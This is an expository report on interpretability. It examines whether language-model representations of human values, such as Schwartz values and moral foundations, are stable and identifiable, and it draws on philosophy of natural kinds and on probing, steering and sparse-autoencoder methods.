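# Stability and identifiability of learned representations of human values

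## Values, activations and what a model can be said to represent

Large language models are neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. In training, they also form internal representations of many of the things that texts are about, including human values. These representations are patterns of numbers that respond when a text involves, for example, fairness or the betrayal of a friend. No engineer wrote them in, so researchers have to infer them from what the network computes, and the inference can go wrong in two ways. The pattern they find might vanish in another language or after further training, or it might be one of many that fit the evidence equally well. Both problems matter to anyone who hopes to use such a pattern to check what an assistant favours, or to adjust the assistant for users who disagree with one another.

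### What people value

Researchers who look for values inside models often take their list from one of two psychological theories. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Norms and attitudes, by contrast, usually concern a particular action or object. He derives ten values from three requirements of human life: people's biological needs, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. He includes conformity, for instance, because groups function badly when members do not restrain impulses that hurt others.

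| Value | What it aims at | Side of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | openness to change |
| Stimulation | excitement and novelty | openness to change |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | success by social standards | self-enhancement |
| Power | status and control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
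| Security | safety and stability | conservation |
| Conformity | restraint of what might upset others | conservation |
| Tradition | respect for inherited customs and ideas | conservation |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people close to oneself | self-transcendence |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature | self-transcendence |

The rows of the table follow a circular order, so universalism is also next to self-direction. Adjacent values share a motive, while values on opposite sides of the circle compete. Achievement is opposite benevolence because pursuing personal success often leaves less time for people who need help, and it is next to power because the same pursuit tends to raise one's standing. Schwartz reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations. The theory has since grown to 19 narrower values, and *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese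 Population* reports that researchers have validated it in more than 80 countries, though results from Chinese samples remain inconsistent.

*Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* recounts that Schwartz and his colleague Bilsky found the ring with a technique that places values close together when people's ratings of them correlate. The ring therefore describes people's priorities. For example, people who care a great deal about power tend to care about achievement too. This does not directly show that people think the two ideas are similar in meaning. Distances inside a single network are a different sort of thing from the distances in the ring, so a researcher who compares them would need to explain any match.

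Moral Foundations Theory covers moral judgement rather than goals in general. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) reduces it to four claims: evolution supplies a "first draft" of the moral mind, organised before experience; culture then edits the draft; quick intuitions come first and reasoning mostly follows; and morality has many foundations because our ancestors faced many recurrent social problems. The original five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (which some papers call purity). Loyalty, on this account, arose from competition between groups, in which people who readily formed cohesive coalitions did better. Sports teams and nations trigger it today, and its typical emotions are group pride and rage at traitors. Graham and colleagues intend the theory to describe how people judge, not to determine who judges rightly, and they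 expected their list to change. Liberty is a candidate sixth foundation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) notes that later revisions divide fairness into equality and proportionality.

Proponents sort the foundations into two groups. Care and fairness, with liberty as a less established member, are "individualizing" because they protect the rights and welfare of persons. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups together by limiting freedom and assigning roles. In *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, Landy and Bartels (2018) tested whether ordinary people sort morality this way. They told 372 participants that someone had committed one kind of violation and asked how likely the same person was to commit another. If people do sort morality this way, someone who pushes into a queue (fairness) should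 seem more likely to ignore an injured stranger (care) than to insult a boss (authority). Instead, the average likelihood ratings were 52% for fairness with care and 57% for fairness with authority. Care, fairness, loyalty and authority clustered together, while sanctity and liberty stood apart.

Landy and Bartels add that the theory concerns evolution and culture, and so need not predict how people organise moral concepts. But *Remapping the foundations of morality* confirmed that existing statistical models of the structure of the theory's standard questionnaire also fit poorly, and proposed a new model. A network whose internals do not split into individualizing and binding halves may therefore accurately reflect the people who wrote its training text.

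### Activations and directions

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models that Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, study, each list has 3,584 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's list separately. Neither step overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it:

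new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at a given layer while it processes a text. In an early layer, the activation at the word "brother" may reflect little more than the word. In later layers, it can also reflect that this brother is a thief and someone is shielding him. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

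The MLP's update is itself a sum, as Han and colleagues exploit in their analysis: each neuron contributes a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how strongly it fires. Since everything enters the stream by addition, one might guess that concepts do too. That guess is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations (2026)* gives a compact form of it, in which each concept C₁ to Cₙ has its own vector and the activation h is their sum:

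h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

A value direction is a line in activation space along which researchers read or change the presence of one value. The idea goes back to word vectors. *I Predict Therefore I Am (2025)* repeats the classic example, in which subtracting the representation of "women" from that of "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". The two results share a direction for gender. Most of the field's tools rely on this idea, among them linear probes (simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activation), steering (adding a vector to the activations while the model runs) and sparse autoencoders (separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary).

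*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models (2026)* distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some features lie approximately along directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all do. Research on values needs only the weak form, but that form is hard to refute because a value with no direction at one layer might have one at the next, or in another model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis (2026)* develops this objection and concludes that a claim of linearity is well defined only relative to a specific model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and an evaluation dataset.

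On this view, the claim that "loyalty is a direction" is incomplete. Yu and colleagues supply the missing details. They derive a loyalty direction at each layer of a named model from about 200 short scenarios, then test whether it also separates Reddit posts that people had labelled with loyalty from other posts. The method passed this test for all five moral foundations in the seven base models they tested (models before the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), although loyalty was the most weakly encoded of the five.

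### Three things that go by the name of a representation

In a short story, a woman learns that her brother has been stealing from the warehouse where they both work. When the manager questions her, she keeps quiet because her brother is family.

A model that can recognise that the story is about loyalty has a value concept, which is an internal representation of loyalty as an idea, whether or not the model acts on it. If a user named Dana comments that she would have done the same because she always stands by her people, and the model uses this remark to predict how she will answer other dilemmas, it has formed a representation of one person's values. If Dana then asks what the sister ought to do and the model says the sister should tell the manager, the model has expressed a value, because its own response puts fairness or honesty ahead of loyalty. The model can understand loyalty, attribute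 it to Dana and recommend against it without contradicting itself.

Psychologists make a similar distinction for people. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* explains that, in Schwartz's theory, the types of value are universal but individuals endorse them to different degrees, so people differ in how they rank them. For example, someone who understands the warehouse story has the concept of loyalty even if they rank loyalty last.

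Which of the three a researcher measures depends largely on where the activations come from. Yu and colleagues give the model scenarios written by other people and record the activation at the last token, so their directions are evidence about value concepts. Han and colleagues let the model answer real users' queries, sort the answers by whether they express a given Schwartz value, and average the activations over the model's own words, which comes much closer to measuring expressed values. The two are still hard to separate completely. An answer that expresses loyalty is also a text about loyalty, so a direction computed from such answers will probably capture some of the concept along with the preference.

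Steering shows that the concept and the preference are connected. When Yu and colleagues pushed activations along the direction for a moral foundation, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted towards that foundation. But this result only covers the model's behaviour under steering. A model may have a loyalty direction that works for steering and still, without steering, advise every sister to go to the manager.

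Neither design examines how the model represents Dana's values. The nearest evidence is behavioural. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work by Simmons on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person prompting them. American-style political labels do give a model some basis for guessing a person's values. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations (2009)* found that liberals favour care and fairness over the other three foundations, while conservatives draw on all five more equally. But a model that flatters a conservative in this way has used a stereotype of a group, which is much less than representing what one particular person cares about. Mimicry also makes the model's own values harder to identify. If the model had told Dana to stay silent, the advice might have reflected her values more than any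 leaning of its own.

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) uses "value" in another sense, taken from reinforcement learning, to mean how likely the model's current approach is to succeed at its task. This report does not cover that sense.

### Stability and identifiability

A representation is stable if it stays the same under a stated change, such as a new prompt, another random seed, a different language or further training. A representation that is stable under one of these changes may not be stable under another. It may also be stable in one of the three senses but not in another. For example, further training might lead a model to advise disclosure where it once advised silence, without changing its concept of loyalty.

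A representation is identifiable if the available evidence determines it, up to a stated set of harmless transformations. Doubling the length of a value direction is harmless for most purposes, since it still lies along the same line. Other transformations are more contentious. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action (2026)* argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations they treat as the same. Until a researcher decides which representations count as the same, there is no definite answer to whether the data single one out.

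A toy case shows that either property can hold without the other. Suppose activations had two entries. The first is 1 when a character in the text stays loyal and 0 otherwise; the second is 1 when the text concerns a family and 0 otherwise. A researcher collects loyalty stories like the one about the warehouse, all of them about families, and compares them with texts about gardening. Every loyalty story gives (1, 1) and every gardening text gives (0, 0). The difference between the averages is therefore (1, 1), and this result is stable because new texts of the same kinds will give it again.

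A weighted sum can give the right scores without representing loyalty. To score loyalty stories 1 and gardening texts 0, weights a and b need only satisfy a + b = 1. The weights (1, 0), which measure loyalty, satisfy this, but so do (0, 1), which measure only family. More repetitions will not help choose between them. Real networks leave far more weights undetermined. Yu and colleagues use roughly 1,200 scenarios, including a control set about social conventions, while an activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries, each needing a weight. Because there are more weights than scenarios, if one set of weights gives every scenario the right score, infinitely many others do too. The separate test on Reddit posts rules some of these out.

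In the toy case, better stories leave only one possible readout. The researcher adds a soldier who will not leave a wounded comrade, (1, 0), and a family dinner at which nobody's loyalty is in question, (0, 1). The dinner has to score 0, so b = 0 and a = 1. Then the developer trains the model further, and the two entries swap. The same stories again fix a single readout, which is now (0, 1). The evidence identified the representation both times, but the representation was not stable, so the old weights would now score the family dinner as an act of loyalty.

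## What makes a cluster of properties a kind

A readout can be identified and stable and still group things that have little in common. For example, a probe trained to respond to texts about either loyalty or gardening might work in every model and every language, but nobody would call it a representation of a value. To rule out such cases, researchers look for coherent groupings, which they call clusters. The word has three meanings in this field, and a cluster in one sense need not be a cluster in another.

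### Three senses of "cluster"

Activations bunch together when those for one group of texts lie closer to each other than to the activations for other texts. Value directions are aligned when the angle between them is small. The usual measure is the cosine of that angle:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Properties co-occur when an individual that has some of them probably has the rest. The individuals could be ducks, people or directions inside a network.

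Suppose again that activations have two entries, and that texts of each type scatter by a few units around these averages:

| Texts | Average activation | Direction from the neutral stories |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | (0, 0) | |
| Neutral stories | (100, 100) | |
| Loyalty stories | (101, 100) | (1, 0) |
| Fairness stories | (100, 101) | (0, 1) |
| Tradition stories | (150, 100) | (50, 0) |

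The loyalty and fairness stories cluster together, with averages only about 1.4 units apart, but their directions are at right angles. The loyalty and tradition directions are perfectly aligned, but their stories form separate clusters 49 units apart.

How often two concepts appear together in text is independent of how closely their directions align. In the warehouse-style stories in the earlier toy case, loyalty and family always appeared together, but their directions were at right angles because each had its own entry. Conversely, a network might have closely aligned directions for loyalty to a feudal lord and loyalty to a brand of shoes, although very few texts mention both.

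Clustering has no agreed definition. In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2018) argues that it cannot have one, because people use cluster analysis for purposes as different as delimiting species and organising databases. For example, some algorithms penalise large distances within a cluster, which makes them a poor choice for a species whose members vary a lot. Real categories also don't have to form clusters. If men and women give much the same answers to an attitude survey, no algorithm will recover the two groups from the answers. Likewise, a value could be a good category for a model without forming a visible cluster in its activations.

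### Boyd's account

Philosophers who ask which groupings are real mostly look at which properties occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. One of the usual criteria is that a kind should support induction. If a few samples of zinc melt at a certain temperature, the next one should too. The chemical elements are the standard example. Every chlorine atom has seventeen protons, every argon atom has eighteen, and no atom falls in between. Species are less clear-cut, since no internal property seems to make an animal a member of its species the way having seventeen protons makes an atom chlorine.

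Richard Boyd developed the homeostatic property cluster account, from the late 1980s onwards, to show that messy groupings can still be natural. He was responding to a challenge he attributed to the philosopher Ian Hacking, that if a kind has fuzzy boundaries, people rather than nature decide what belongs to it. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, doubt that Hacking intended this challenge.

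Taylor (2018) summarises Boyd's answer in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*. Members of a kind share a cluster of properties, though a member may lack some of them. A homeostatic mechanism generates the cluster and keeps it together. Because the same mechanism operates in every member, what scientists learn about some members probably holds for the others. Boyd also requires that the cluster contain many properties, and that they matter to the science that studies them.

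Mallards have webbed feet, flat bills and a characteristic call, and a bird with two of these very likely has the third. A mallard that hatches with deformed feet is still a mallard. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, quotes the mechanisms that Boyd thinks hold species together, including gene exchange within populations, reproductive isolation from other populations, shared selection pressures and constraints on development. Mallards mate mostly with mallards, so the genes for their feet and bills keep circulating in the same population. Ducks that swim badly tend to leave fewer offspring. But mallards sometimes breed with other ducks, and there may be no fact about which species the hybrids belong to. Boyd's account predicts such borderline cases because the mechanisms work imperfectly. It also explains why a vet who finds that a drug damages the kidneys of twenty mallards should not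 give it to another.

### Stability without a mechanism

Slater would keep the requirement that the cluster be stable and drop the requirement that a mechanism make it so. His first objection is that a mechanism does not guarantee stability. A thermostat is a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism, but if its wiring is faulty, the guest room will still be cold on some nights. A robot could switch the thermostat back on, but the robot might fail too. The guest needs a steady temperature, whatever produces it.

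Slater also denies that stability requires a mechanism. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* are so alike that biologists at first thought them physically identical, yet they do not interbreed, so gene exchange between them cannot explain the properties they share. On Slater's view, these properties persist largely because nothing has disturbed them. A defender of Boyd could reply that reproduction is the mechanism, because it copies traits faithfully. Slater finds this ad hoc, since reproduction also allows the variation that makes species diverge, and it would count as a stabiliser only when nothing overrode it. This objection seems too quick, because by his own account a thermostat is homeostatic while it works, even if it sometimes shorts out.

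The positive part of his proposal is more useful here. He distinguishes two ways for a cluster to be stable. It has instance stability if individuals that have the properties tend to keep them. It has "cliquish" stability if finding some of the properties is good evidence for the rest, however long they last. Slater's illustration is a group of friends: if three of them are at the mall, the other two are probably there as well, though all five may leave in a minute. Let φ be the whole cluster and φ₁, φ₂ and so on be smaller groups of properties within it. Then φ is cliquishly stable if, for many such groups and every relevant supposition p:

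if p were true, having φ₁ would still make having φ probable

The same must hold when one supposition is made on top of another. Slater excludes suppositions that break the laws of nature or contradict the probabilities themselves. Which of the others are relevant depends on the field. He takes an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. Anthropologists have believed that everyone of entirely Native American descent has blood type O or A, because the small group that crossed from Siberia happened not to carry the allele for type B. A slightly warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have made this false. An emergency doctor can ignore that possibility, because it has no bearing on what might save the patient.

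A network can easily have one kind of stability without the other. In the toy case, the old loyalty direction lost its properties when further training swapped the two entries, so it lacked instance stability. The properties could still have cliquish stability if, both before and after the swap, any direction that picks out loyalty in stories about soldiers also picks it out in stories about siblings. A researcher who tracked only the old direction would not detect this.

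Onishi and Serpico think Slater has given up too much. In 2013, biologists found tiny gears that synchronise a young planthopper's hind legs when it jumps. We would expect other young planthoppers to have them too, because such a complex structure is unlikely to be an accident. But the gears were not among the properties people had used to define the species, so the stability of that known cluster gives no reason to expect them in other planthoppers. We expect them because we think some genetic, developmental or selective process produced them. Similarly, solid and molten gold have quite different properties, and it is hard to explain why they are two states of one substance without mentioning what underlies both.

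Organisms also change their properties as they develop. A tadpole, for example, shares few visible features with the frog it becomes. Serpico and Guala's proposal to treat kinds as robust trajectories instead of steady states fits such cases well. On that view, a value representation that changed during training could still belong to a kind if its changes followed a reliable course.

Slater accepts that looking for mechanisms can help scientists decide whether a cluster is stable, and objects only to including mechanisms in the definition of a kind. The planthopper example shows a drawback of leaving them out. Stability is enough for predictions about properties already in the cluster, but inferring a new property requires some idea of what produced the old ones.

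### Who decides what counts

If we put the mechanism back, we return to a different worry, raised by the philosopher Carl Craver. If each kind has its own mechanism, scientists who find two mechanisms behind schizophrenia should split it into two disorders. But to count mechanisms, they have to decide where one ends and its surroundings begin, and how much detail to describe it in. Mechanisms also may not match clusters one to one. People can acquire HIV in several ways and end up with the same symptoms, while late-stage syphilis, which has a single cause, can produce different symptoms in different patients. Someone interested in prevention will divide these cases differently from someone interested in treatment.

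Muhammad Ali Khalidi has tried to do without mechanisms in this strict sense by treating kinds as highly connected points in a network of causes. Onishi and Serpico argue that the same worry applies to his account. If gold has some property at either of two temperatures, one can draw the temperature as part of the point that represents gold or as a background condition, and the causal facts do not determine which is correct. They conclude that any good account of kinds will still involve human interests. They do not think this makes kinds arbitrary, because whether a classification serves the purpose people choose depends on the world.

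Such choices can prolong a dispute, as they have in psychology. Paul Griffiths argues that emotions are too varied to form a kind, and would remove the word "emotion" from scientific psychology. Louis Charland replies that all emotions are felt, evaluative states. Edouard Machery wants to drop "concept" for similar reasons, because he thinks the word covers three separate kinds: prototypes (summaries of typical features), exemplars (memories of particular cases) and theories (knowledge of how things work). Daniel Weiskopf objects that concepts of every type can combine, as "wooden" and "spoon" do in "wooden spoon". Machery answers that the different types probably combine by different processes.

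Taylor argues that the two sides disagree because they apply Boyd's account, which both accept, at different levels of detail. The account requires "many" shared properties but doesn't say how many or how specific they must be, so it cannot settle the disagreement. Taylor suggests looking at which properties successful research relies on. In studies of lambs, the general idea that emotions are appraisals gave researchers a reason to look for emotional behaviour. They then tested the narrower predictions that sudden events would startle a lamb and raise its heart rate, and that novel events would make it turn to look. Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether emotions as a whole are a kind. The same could be true of "loyalty" in a language model. Loyalty to kin, to a nation and to an employer might have enough in common to predict a model's behaviour roughly, while better predictions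 would require treating them separately.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, defines natural kinds as the categories that serve us and also most "neighbouring" inquirers, whose aims and abilities differ somewhat from ours. Including the neighbours limits how much the definition depends on our own interests. Otherwise, people who cared only about three ceiling fans and a geranium would make those four objects a natural kind. Such widely useful categories exist partly because properties co-occur, so two inquirers who care about different properties in the same cluster will arrive at the same category. Some categories also have many uses, as "neuron" does in explaining the behaviour of both snails and seals. Franklin-Hall accepts that we decide how near a neighbour has to be. The idea still suggests a practical check. If a researcher who wants to detect loyalty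 in online posts and another who wants to change a model's advice arrive at the same representation, it is less likely to be an artefact of either project.

### A precedent in artificial systems

Reynolds (2025) applies Boyd's account to AI, but to abilities rather than values. *From Checklists to Clusters* responds to a proposal for measuring artificial general intelligence that tests a system once, in ten equally weighted areas such as reasoning and long-term memory. Reynolds argues that human intelligence is a homeostatic property cluster, in which abilities tend to occur together and processes such as neural development and memory consolidation help keep them together under stress. The paper concludes that evaluations of machines should give more weight to abilities that others depend on and check whether abilities last.

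Reynolds proposes three indices to check this. The first compares a system's pattern of scores before and after a disturbance, such as a delay or the loss of a search tool. It equals (1 + r)/2, where r is the average correlation between the patterns. The second measures how much newly taught material the system retains in later sessions, and the third measures whether it corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts. The overall score is the cube root of their product, so one very low index reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. A system with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 scores about 0.54 instead of 0.67. Because correlation ignores overall level, a system that lost half its score in every area would still get a perfect 1 on the first index, so Reynolds also reports the change in level.

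The paper is a proposal with illustrative figures and does not test any system. Its suggested weights come partly from correlations between abilities across people, which Reynolds admits are a substitute for causal evidence about machines. More importantly for the comparison with Boyd, the indices can show that abilities persist, but a system could score high on all three without anyone knowing why. In practice, the indices are closer to Slater's account than to the one Reynolds adopts.

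### Four tests for a value representation

These disputes leave four tests for a candidate kind such as a loyalty direction, and a candidate may pass only some of them.

1. Do its properties co-occur? For a loyalty direction, the properties include which texts it picks out and how steering along it changes the model's answers. In Yu and colleagues' results for the moral foundations, these roughly went together.
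2. Does the grouping support prediction in new cases? The new cases should include properties that nobody used to find the direction, as the planthopper's gears were new. The researcher also has to say how finely the grouping divides loyalty, or the test will end in the same stalemate as the dispute over emotions.
3. Does it survive disturbance? A researcher has to name the disturbance, and say whether the particular direction must survive it or only the tendency of its properties to occur together.
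4. Does a mechanism explain that survival? Boyd requires one and Slater does not.

Researchers can too easily credit a network with a mechanism that keeps its properties together. Once a developer stops training a model, its weights stay fixed, and the same text will produce essentially the same activations next year. No mechanism has to maintain this, just as none has to maintain the likeness between two undisturbed fruit flies. A representation's survival needs a homeostatic explanation only when something, such as further training, has tended to change it. Even then, a researcher would need to remove the supposed mechanism and see whether the properties still occur together.

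## How a value is read out of a model's activations

Researchers have to find a loyalty direction before they can run these tests on it. Most start with two sets of texts, one that expresses the value and one that doesn't. They record the model's activations on both and compute a direction that separates the two sets of activations. They may then steer the model along that direction to see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder instead extract components from unlabelled activations first, then work out what each one responds to.

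An early result of this kind came from text embeddings, which summarise a whole passage as one list of numbers. Using a single direction in OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, researchers could pick the more pleasant of two everyday scenarios 73.7% of the time. One pair contrasted a new toothbrush that felt soft with one that hurt the gums. They took the direction along which the differences between scenarios varied most, and used human labels only to decide which end meant "pleasant".

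### Choosing the texts and the activations

In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction for each of Schwartz's ten values. When they simply asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value of security, the positive texts kept mentioning things that were "online", "digital" or "financial". Only 3 of the 25 most frequent words in the positive texts were also among the 25 most frequent in the negative ones, so a classifier could have done well on these texts by detecting talk about computers.

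The ConVA method controls for this by pairing the texts. GPT-4o first writes a positive text, in which a school principal, Ms. Carter, introduces an anti-bullying programme so that students feel safe. It then rewrites the text to express the opposite value, changing as little else as possible, so Ms. Carter now decides that students should handle conflicts themselves. With pairs like this, the two lists shared 17 of their 25 words. Three people checked 200 of the texts and judged 95% to 99% of them suitable.

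Pairing works because subtraction removes whatever the two texts share. Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared part h and a part v that depends on the value:

x⁺ − x⁻ = (h + v⁺) − (h + v⁻) = v⁺ − v⁻

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), this isolates the behaviour of interest, but only if nothing else differs within the pairs. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) covers a case where something else does differ. It looks for a direction for whether an answer is correct, but the model also has its own opinion about whether the answer is correct. If the model judged every answer rightly, the two would be inseparable, as loyalty and family were in the warehouse-style stories, so the researcher needs pairs in which the model's judgement is wrong.

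Ms. Carter's two decisions differ in more than security. She acts in one and declines to act in the other, and most readers will approve of her acting. A direction computed from many such pairs might therefore partly represent general approval. Jin and colleagues checked their vectors by listing the tokens each made most likely. For achievement, these included "perseverance" and "persistence". For security, they included "diligence" and "awareness", but also "/security" and "Installing", which seem to come from software. Pairing may not have removed the digital sense of "security", although stray bits of code also appeared among the tokens for benevolence.

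The researcher also has to decide which tokens and which layer to record activations from. Yu and colleagues used only the last token of each scenario. Others average over all the tokens, which includes more of the text but dilutes a signal that appears at only a few words. Researchers usually try many layers and keep the one that works best, so they need new texts for the final test. Otherwise, some of the success will come from picking a layer that happened to do well on the texts used to choose it.

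### Two directions from the same activations

The difference-in-means vector needs no training. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations for the positive and negative texts, then

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

and the score of a new activation x is θ · x. A linear probe instead learns its weights w and a constant b from the labelled texts. In the common version, logistic regression, the probe estimates the probability that a text expresses the value:

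P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Training adjusts w and b so that P is close to 1 for positive texts and close to 0 for negative ones. The value direction is w, usually scaled to length 1. Researchers normally add a penalty on large weights in w, which also picks a single w when there are too few texts to determine it.

The two methods can disagree even with unlimited data. Suppose activations have two entries, neutral stories average (0, 0) and loyalty stories average (1, 0), so that θ = (1, 0). Within each set, both entries have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, which means that a story with a high first entry usually has a high second entry too. Call this covariance matrix Σ. If both sets form bell-shaped clouds, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to

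Σ⁻¹θ = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

This points along (1, −0.8). The cosine of its angle with θ is 1/√1.64, or about 0.78, so the two directions are about 39 degrees apart.

The second entry helps the classifier even though its average is the same for both sets. Suppose the second entry tracks how dramatic a story is, and drama also raises the first entry. The classifier can then subtract the part of the first entry that drama accounts for. This keeps the gap between the averages at 1 but reduces the variance of the score from 1 to 1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.64 = 0.36. With equal numbers of each type of story, the classifier sorts about 80% of them correctly, compared with 69% for the mean difference.

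Both directions are right, but for different purposes. The mean difference is the average change in activations when loyalty enters a story, while the classifier's direction is best for detecting loyalty. Steering along the classifier's direction would push the model towards loyalty and away from drama. This might explain a result in Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which compared the two methods on true and false statements. The mean difference was about as accurate as logistic regression, and changing activations along the mean difference had more effect on the model's outputs.

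A successful probe of either kind shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract information about the value, but the model might not use that information. For example, its activations might encode the length of the warehouse story even though this encoding does not affect what it advises the sister to do.

### Steering

To test for influence, researchers change the activations and see what happens. In the simplest version, they add a fixed multiple of a value direction v at a chosen layer:

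x → x + αv

ConVA calculates the amount separately for each activation. It adds just enough to raise the probe's probability to a target P₀. With v of length 1, the amount is

ε = (log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − w · x − b) / |w|

For example, if the target probability is 0.9 (log-odds of about 2.2), the current score w · x + b is −1 and w has length 2, then ε is (2.2 + 1)/2 = 1.6. If the activation already meets the target, ConVA adds nothing. A separate classifier, the gate, turns steering off for queries unrelated to the value.

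Jin and colleagues compared ConVA with mean-difference steering in Llama-2-7b-chat. Three human raters judged that ConVA made answers favour the target value 79% to 87% of the time, compared with 47% to 52% for mean-difference steering. They rated nearly all of ConVA's answers as fluent, but only about 86% of the other method's. The comparison doesn't show that ConVA's directions are better, because ConVA also varies the amount of steering and applies it at many layers. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict *The Geometry of Truth*, although they seem to. ConVA's gate greatly reduced the harm that steering did to the model's other abilities. On four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the model's average score fell from 0.476 to 0.272 under steering without the gate, but only to 0.455 with it.

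Even if steering works, the model may not use the direction when nobody intervenes, since steering can produce activations that ordinary text never does. Very strong steering often produces nonsense. A useful control is to add a random vector of the same length. If that changes the answers just as much, the effect is not specific to the value direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and mean differences can only find a value that the researcher already had in mind. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₘ, without labels. The dictionary typically has many more directions than the activation has entries, and a weighted sum of them approximates the activation:

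x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The encoder computes the weights as f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the weights:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so only a few features account for any one activation. A researcher then reads the texts on which a feature is active and names it, for example "loyalty to family". *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have used such features to explain models and to steer them, and that some have built causal graphs of values from them.

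Each feature is only a candidate component, because the training objective rewards compact reconstruction and does not require a feature for each human concept. A dictionary might represent the warehouse story well with one feature for families and another for keeping secrets, and have none for loyalty. Even a feature labelled "loyalty" might respond to something narrower. The researcher still has to check it against labelled texts, as with a probe, and steer along its direction to see whether it affects behaviour.

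### From abstract descriptions to concrete cases

Zhang and colleagues combined probes and steering. They asked whether what a probe learns from abstract discussion of a value also applies to particular events and choices. They tested six open models with roughly three to nine billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The ten values they studied were patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest.

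For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 related sentences and 400 unrelated ones. Either GPT-4o or the model under study (the paper is inconsistent about which) then explained each sentence in up to 80 words. GPT-4o scored every word of these explanations from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. The probes learned to predict these scores from the output of an MLP, using 90% of the explanations for training.

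The next test applied the probes to three kinds of text: the remaining abstract explanations, stories about events, and the models' own analyses of such stories. In one story about curiosity, children find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, but the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models and on all three kinds of text, the probes gave higher scores to texts about their target value than to texts about the other values. Their scores for the stories also agreed well with ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

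The results for stories are the most convincing. Zhang and colleagues describe the third test as a test of reasoning about decisions, but they prompted the model to analyse a story "only from the perspective of human-value". The model's reply may well name the value, which would make the value much easier for the probe to detect.

Steering also changed how the models judged concrete cases and which choices they recommended. In one story, a baker whose son is a soldier always adds an extra bun to soldiers' orders. Qwen3-8B normally answered that this had nothing to do with patriotism, but when steered along the patriotism direction, it answered that it did. Llama3-8B normally recommended going on a long-planned hike despite exhaustion, but when steered towards rest, it recommended rescheduling. The prompt for writing these dilemmas put the option that favoured the value first, so it would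 be worth swapping the options to check that steering doesn't just push the model towards the first answer.

For the abstract explanations, steering had no visible effect. The average probability that the model called a text relevant stayed around 50%, whatever the steering strength. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as "stable representational anchors" which resist change, or that these texts lie in "safe regions" where steering has hardly any observable effect.

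The second explanation is much more plausible. The average was near 50% because the model rated some texts as almost certainly relevant and others as almost certainly not. Suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds of "relevant" for every text. A text at 50% rises to 88%. But a text at 99% rises only to 99.9%, and a text at 1% rises only to 7%. The average of those two moves from 50% to about 53%, even though the internal effect is the same. Zhang and colleagues removed texts with polarised judgements from the concrete tests, but not from the abstract one. To show that abstract values are anchors, they would need to test abstract descriptions that the model rates near 50%, or compare log-odds instead of probabilities.

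### What a probe has to be checked against

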